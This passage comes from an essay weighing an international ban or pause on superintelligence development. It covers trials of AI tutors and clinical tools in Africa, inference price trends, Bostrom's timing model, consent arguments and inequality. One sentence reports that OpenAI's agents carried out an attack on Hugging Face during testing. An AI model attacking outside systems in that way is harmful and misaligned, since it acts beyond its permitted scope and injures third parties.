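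After six weeks, the chosen students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost the draw, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's regular exam, which covered the whole year. De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling, which implies that students there usually learn very little in a year. The other students got no extra lessons, so the chosen students' additional supervised practice, up to 18 hours, may explain part of the difference.

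In a trial in Ghana that De Simone and colleagues cite, students who could use an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations. But in a trial in Türkiye, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% worse than others once they had to work without it, though prompts that made the model act more like a tutor largely prevented this.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. About half of the clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o, which checked their notes in the background and interrupted them only over serious problems. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. It is less clear whether their patients recovered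 better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

AI advice to small businesses had weaker results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial in which 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs received either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The adviser had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they followed and how.

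The trials in Nigeria and Kenya used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill would leave legal. Miotti's 2023 proposal would have banned their use. People can still lose access to a legal model if its owner stops offering it, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. But Penda built its tool to allow switching between models, and anyone with enough chips can now run open-weight models at least as capable as GPT-4o.

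The draft treaty would still allow developers to adapt a model to a local language. Under its limit on further training, a developer could train an existing model with 70 billion weights on about 240 billion more tokens, far more text than exists online in Hausa. The House version of the American pause is stricter on this point because it forbids fine-tuning any covered system.

Korom and colleagues think the main obstacle to using AI in medicine is now getting models into daily use, rather than the models' quality. Clinicians consulted an earlier version of Penda's tool, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits. Before that, simple software without a language model, together with other improvements, had helped raise compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. If Korom and colleagues are right, clinics could get years of further benefit from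 existing models.

### Would present abilities keep getting cheaper?

According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. Someone who gets five answers of 500 tokens a day uses about 900,000 tokens a year, so the yearly cost of serving that person fell from about $18 to 6 cents. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. A small model that matches an older one on an English exam may still be worse in Yoruba, so these figures probably overstate the gain for many people in poor countries.

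Most of the fall in price came from research. Developers learned to get the same ability from much smaller models, and engineers found ways to run them with fewer operations. Chips improved more slowly. Epoch estimates that their performance per dollar rose by about 30% a year. If a ban ended the software gains and only chips kept improving, a tenfold price cut, which took about nine months at the earlier pace, would take almost nine years.

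That is a pessimistic case. The research limits in MIRI's November draft might let engineers make an existing model cheaper to run, though many techniques for doing so also make training cheaper. Developers could also keep training small models. Within the limit of 10^24 operations, they could train a model with 8 billion weights on about 21 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for its Llama 3.1 model of that size. The sponsors of the American bill haven't proposed comparable limits on efficiency research, so prices would probably fall faster under their pause than under the treaty.

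Registering chips would add some paperwork and inspection costs, but these should be small compared with the price of the chips. The number of chips available to serve users matters more. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024 and $2 billion on running models for users. If a ban freed even half of the computing power used for research and training to serve users, prices could drop for a while. They could rise again as chips wore out if the coalition had capped production.

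### Bostrom's argument against waiting

Some benefits may require much stronger AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped bring the dangers of such AI to public attention, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could lose a great deal by waiting for it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

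He starts with a choice between building it now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live about 1,400 more years. Building it now therefore increases a person's expected lifespan if:

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom's argument holds for any risk below 97%. If the benefit were only 20 extra years, the cut-off would be 33%. The argument therefore weighs heavily against a permanent ban only if one accepts the figure of 1,400 years.

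A temporary halt is different because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom calculates how long it is worth waiting:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't wait | Don't wait | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18% after a year.

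These results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly chance of dying of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The real rate is lower because most people are still young: 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. Waiting another year makes sense roughly as long as it lowers the risk by more than the person's chance of dying that year. With the real death rate, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about ten years instead of eight months.

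How long to wait also depends on how impatient people are. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and superintelligence lengthens life without improving it, Bostrom's model gives a wait of 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls 1% a year. If life afterwards would be twice as good, the wait drops to zero.

Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. But because Kenya's population is younger than Germany's, the average Kenyan is less likely than the average German to die during a short halt. Around 0.8% of Kenyans die each year, compared with about 1.2% of Germans.

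He would move quickly towards the necessary capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. Drafters of a development ban want to stop before such a system exists. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence for their position, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also lists ways an international prohibition could go wrong. It could become permanent, drive work into secret projects, or create a system of control that governments later abuse. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the halt, development could restart dangerously fast. Bostrom is more open to the United States and China agreeing to briefly suspend large training runs. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. A reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, apparently by Bostrom, adds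 that he wouldn't endorse the paper's way of valuing outcomes, all things considered.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive. If the survival of later generations also counts, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, as he argued in 2003. But McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence might protect humanity from other disasters, such as engineered diseases. A delay therefore tends to reduce the total danger only if the risk from AI is high compared with those other risks.

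### When a halt is worth it to one person

A simple version of the calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a halt lasts a fixed number of years and developers then build superintelligence. For one person, the halt is worth it if:

risk removed × years at stake > chance of dying during the halt × chance the later attempt succeeds × extra years

The extra years are those that successful superintelligence would add to the person's life. The years at stake are the extra years plus those the person would have left without it. The formula slightly understates the value of a halt because it leaves out the years people would live before a later attempt, if that attempt failed.

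Take an average person with 40 years left, 1,360 extra years to gain and an 8% chance of dying within ten years. If a ten-year halt cuts the risk from 20% to 10%:

Years saved: 0.10 × 1,400 = 140

Years lost: 0.08 × 0.90 × 1,360 ≈ 98

The halt is worth it, but not by much. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Person and halt | Fall in risk | Years saved | Years lost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
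| Average person, 10 years | 20% to 10% | 140 | 98 | Yes |
| 20-year-old in a rich country, 10 years | 20% to 10% | 142 | 12 | Yes |
| 75-year-old, 10 years | 20% to 10% | 137 | 490 | No |
| Average person, 10 years | 20% to 19% | 14 | 88 | No |
| Average person, 30 years | 20% to 5% | 210 | 323 | No |
| Average person, 30 years | 95% to 20% | 1,050 | 272 | Yes |
| Average person, 10 years, only 20 extra years to gain | 20% to 10% | 6 | 1.4 | Yes |

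The table assumes that the 20-year-old has a 1% chance of dying within ten years, that the 75-year-old has a 40% chance, and that a quarter of people now alive would die within 30 years.

When the possible gain in lifespan is huge, its exact size hardly matters. A halt is worthwhile for a person if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than their own chance of dying while it lasts. So someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without decades of research can support MIRI's long halt, while someone who starts from a 20% risk can reject it using the same arithmetic. A halt that produces no safety research delays the gain without reducing the risk, so the lack of a funded research programme in MIRI's November draft is a serious weakness.

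A ban that allows medical AI would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom accepts that waiting as long as 50 years could make sense if other medical progress sharply reduced deaths. No one knows how much of that progress narrower AI tools could provide.

The estimate of 1,360 extra years also depends on everyone getting the treatment. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries would benefit most, but the answer changes the result for the people he expects to be in the greatest hurry. A woman in rural Malawi with 40 years left would face the full risk of extinction whether or not she could get the treatment. If she had a one-in-ten chance of getting it, the highest risk worth accepting to build superintelligence now instead of never would fall from 97% to 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would fall to 25%.

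### People who have no say

Nearly 80% of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If a company in either country lost control of a superintelligence, those people could die along with everyone else, though most of them had no part in building it and no share in the profits. An access restriction might protect them from some criminals and hostile governments, but not from this loss of control. This is a strong moral reason for a development ban, however useful the system would have been to its owners.

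The people making the decision may also accept more risk than others should. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more, because they care about the extra years they might gain and give no weight to future generations.

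The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the driver, unlike the head of the AI company, asks his passengers first.

Getting everyone's consent to AI is harder than getting a patient's consent to an operation. A patient can refuse, but if each of eight billion people could veto a technology, no large project would ever go ahead. If some people can't refuse, they haven't consented by the medical standard. Häggström therefore argues for collective consent through elections in which voters understand the risks and AI is a central issue. *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, calls for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population"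 before anyone builds superintelligence.

He also warns against judging each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. If each release carried that risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be:

0.98^35 ≈ 49%

Nobody knows the real risk of releasing a model, and the risks of successive models aren't independent. But Häggström is right that a limit on risk has to cover all the companies together.

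The demand for consent also creates a problem for supporters of a ban. A man with cancer in Lagos hasn't agreed to wait 20 years for a possible cure, and under MIRI's draft the American and Chinese governments would decide for him. Häggström's rule would require consent to build the technology but not to hold it back. This difference is defensible because voters can end a halt if they change their minds, while nobody can undo extinction. That doesn't help someone who dies during the halt, but it is a good reason to require stronger consent for building than for waiting. It is also a reason to have the halt lapse unless governments renew it, preferably with a vote for countries outside the two leading powers.

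### Does a ban preserve today's inequality?

Critics can reasonably object that a ban would freeze today's unequal distribution of AI computing power. The ban would stop Indian companies from catching up, so India's government might see the treaty as discriminatory, as it did the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Supporters can reply that the gap might grow without a ban. The leading companies can use today's models to build better ones, and countries with few chips have little chance of overtaking them. A halt at least stops the leaders from moving further ahead, whereas export controls are meant to preserve a lead. MIRI's draft also freezes the size of training runs but not chip ownership, so a member could keep buying chips and use them to run open-weight models for its hospitals and schools.

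These replies are convincing on access to present AI but weaker on who profits from it. During the halt, companies that already had models above the limit would face no new competitors at that level, and they could earn a great deal from this over several decades. To remedy this, governments could require them to license those models at cost to approved operators in other countries. Publishing the weights would spread the benefits more widely, but governments couldn't then withdraw a model that proved dangerous.

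Members could also set aside some chips for poorer countries. At about $1.60 per user a year, basic access for three billion people would cost roughly $4.8 billion a year and take about 270,000 H100s. The chips would use around 380 megawatts, less than CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease in Malaysia. Phones and electricity would add to the cost, but a coalition asking poor countries to give up future AI could afford to give them much better access to existing AI.
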